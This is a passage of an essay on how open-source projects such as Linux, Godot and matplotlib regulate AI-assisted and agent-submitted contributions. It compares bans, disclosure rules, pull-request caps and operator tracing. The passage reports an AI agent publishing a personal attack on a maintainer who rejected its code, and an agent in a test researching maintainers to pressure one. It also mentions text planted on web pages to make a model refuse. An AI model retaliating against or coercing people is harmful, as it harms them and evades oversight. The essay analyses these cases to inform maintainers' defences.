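On 8 October, the senior maintainers agreed to drop the tag. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, wanted some other disclosure requirement in its place. He argued that a rule makes a project's expectations clear even if some people cheat, and that the kernel had always had cheaters and rejected their work. Torvalds refused to judge people by their tools and wrote, "I expect people to understand what they are doing." Pinchart is right that a rule can guide honest contributors, but few maintainers had been asking about AI use, so the tag had little effect on how they reviewed code. Another developer, Arnd Bergmann, saw some use for a "Not-assisted-by" tag because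 it would help him decide whom to spend time helping, a reason much like Blender's.

The current Linux kernel documentation no longer mentions the tag but still makes a person fully responsible for each contribution. It also tells AI assistants that find a bug to try to reproduce it, write a fix and test it, but never to send anything themselves. Maintainers would still like to know how a contributor made a patch. According to LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they suggested putting this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. LPAR objects that if nobody records which parts AI wrote, developers may be unable to claim US copyright in Linux or enforce its licence. But most people left the tag off, so keeping it wouldn't have provided that record.

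Linux also has help that most projects lack. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) describes a system that runs several advanced AI models on each patch to filter out problems that one of them has made up. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026) reports that AI-written fixes now outnumber AI bug reports in one part of the kernel, though Torvalds thinks most other parts haven't reached that point. This is encouraging for a permissive policy, but a project with two volunteers and no budget for AI reviewers is unlikely to match it.

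### Limits on newcomers

Godot's maintainers, who ban most AI use, and Torvalds, who welcomes it, both want to make contributing harder for newcomers. At the October meeting, Torvalds complained about a growing number of patches from people who knew neither the kernel nor how to use the tools. Linux 7.3 had nearly 800 first-time contributors, a healthy number, but Cro would want to know how many will stay, and the figure doesn't show that.

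At Godot, people with three or fewer merged pull requests will need permission before they submit a new feature or reorganise a lot of code. They can start with bug fixes and documentation. The rule gives maintainers time to get to know them, and nobody has to work out whether they used AI. But it also slows down skilled newcomers who don't use AI, and a few merged changes don't prove that someone is trustworthy, since the xz attacker also began with small, harmless patches.

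Such limits are still uncommon in written policies. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures, and only 32 of them fell into seven rarer kinds that included limits on newcomers and caps on pull requests.

GitHub now lets maintainers enforce some of these limits automatically. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) came out on 13 February, one day after Willison linked to Shambaugh's account of the attack, so GitHub almost certainly didn't build the settings in response. Maintainers can turn pull requests off, which also hides existing ones, or let only collaborators open them. In June, GitHub added a cap on open pull requests from people without write access and an option to let only collaborators open issues, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026).

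With a cap of three open pull requests per account, the burst sent to Kyverno would have left its maintainers with three hours of reviewing instead of 20, assuming an hour per request. To open another, the sender would have had to wait until the maintainers dealt with one of the three, or use a second account.

The collaborators-only setting has a more serious drawback. GitHub defines collaborators as people with write access, so a maintainer who wants to let a promising newcomer submit a change must also let them alter the repository. That is fine for a group whose members already trust one another, but it is a dangerous way to try out strangers. Ghostty's vouching system avoids the problem because it approves people only to submit work.

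### How the rules compare

No single rule deals with all the problems that maintainers complain about.

| Problem | Blanket ban | Ban on autonomous agents only | Disclosure with responsibility | Invitation-only access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Lets reviewers quickly close work that is openly AI-generated | Removes openly automated submissions, but not AI output that people paste in | Helps little unless reviewers may also close poor work quickly | Keeps out nearly all submissions from strangers |
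| Copyright doubt | Reduces it, if contributors obey | Leaves it for AI code that people submit | Makes a person answerable but leaves ownership unsettled | Leaves it if invited people use AI |
| Loss of mentoring | Saves time for people who write their own code, but excludes AI users who would learn | Stops reviewers from teaching a machine that nobody is watching | Lets reviewers choose whom to teach, if people are honest | Saves time for known contributors, but newcomers need another way in |
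| Hidden AI use | Gives AI users a strong reason to hide it | Gives operators a reason to pose as the author | Works only if honesty costs people little | Makes it harder to hide from colleagues who know the contributor |
| Retaliation | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Leaves fewer requests to refuse, but doesn't stop attacks over being shut out |

Copyright is the only issue on which a blanket ban clearly does better than the narrower rules. A cap or an invitation system limits the volume of contributions more effectively, because it works even when reviewers can't recognise AI-generated code. The comparison is less clear for mentoring. LLVM's reserved tasks and Godot's limit on newcomers protect part of it, but reviewers still have to find out whether they are teaching anyone, and a ban gives them a simpler rule to cite.

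A project whose main problem is overload could combine a cap with LLVM's rules and lose less good work than it would under a ban. Zig's maintainers would probably still prefer their ban, because they want a community of people who improve by writing code themselves.

### After the refusal

All of these rules control what enters a project. MJ Rathbun published its attack on its own blog after Shambaugh had turned down its code. Matplotlib's policy gave him a reason to reject the code, but it did not restrict what the agent could do next. Blocking the account at once would have stopped the agent from commenting on matplotlib's pages, but not from writing the same post.

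A ban can increase the risk of retaliation because maintainers may refuse more submissions. Suppose agents openly submit 100 changes to a project and 30 are good enough to merge. The maintainers would refuse 70 without a ban and all 100 with one. If 1% of refusals lead to an attack, the expected number of attacks rises from 0.7 to 1. To prevent any increase, the ban would have to discourage at least 30 of the submissions.

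A project could protect its maintainers by not having refusals come from one identifiable person. LLVM has a standard reply, but a maintainer still has to post it. A project could post such replies from a shared account, or let software close requests, as Ghostty does. An agent could still find someone to blame, because a project's public history usually shows who works on it. The agent in the AISI test researched the maintainers before putting pressure on one of them.

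Refusing as a team probably helps more by giving the person under attack colleagues who will defend the decision, as Shambaugh had. A sole maintainer can't arrange that. Automatic refusals also hinder mentoring, because a newcomer who gets a form reply learns nothing about what was wrong with the code.

Hosting platforms can act against an agent's account, and Shambaugh wants them to have a duty to enforce rules on AI agents. GitHub was well placed to act in his case because the agent submitted code and stored its website's files there. But an operator can open a new account or move a blog to another company, and Shambaugh points out that people can copy an agent endlessly. A platform that removed every suspected agent would also make the same mistakes as reviewers who guess at AI use. It would do better to remove personal attacks whoever wrote them, since it can judge a post without knowing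 whether its author is human.

Some people tried to disable MJ Rathbun. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog reported that they had filled its GitHub pages with text that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. The commenter thought this was also why Claude stopped when Shambaugh asked it to research his own case. The text would have been a poor defence against an agent whose operator switched between several companies' models, and it may have hindered Shambaugh's research.

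Shambaugh also calls for laws or rules that would identify AI agents, let people trace them to their owners and make operators liable. While looking for MJ Rathbun's operator, he suggested that anyone claiming to run the agent send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of its accounts. This would prove that the person controlled the agent but let them remain anonymous, so a victim still wouldn't know whom to sue. A platform could go further by recording each operator's identity at registration and releasing it only after serious abuse. Careless but honest operators would probably register, but someone planning an attack could run an unregistered agent and pass it off as a person.

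If operators are liable only for attacks they order, they have an incentive not to read what their agents write. Making them liable for anything an agent publishes would give them a reason to check. MJ Rathbun's operator could have switched the agent off, but left it running for six days after the attack. This weakens the agent's argument, made in a comment, that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions.

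Tracing could also harm the people it is meant to protect. Many human contributors use aliases, including most of the people who report security flaws to curl. If platforms demanded everyone's real name to catch hidden agents, a leak or careless disclosure would make contributors who use aliases easier to attack. A register limited to agents' operators would avoid most of that risk, but it would miss any operator who claimed to be an ordinary contributor.
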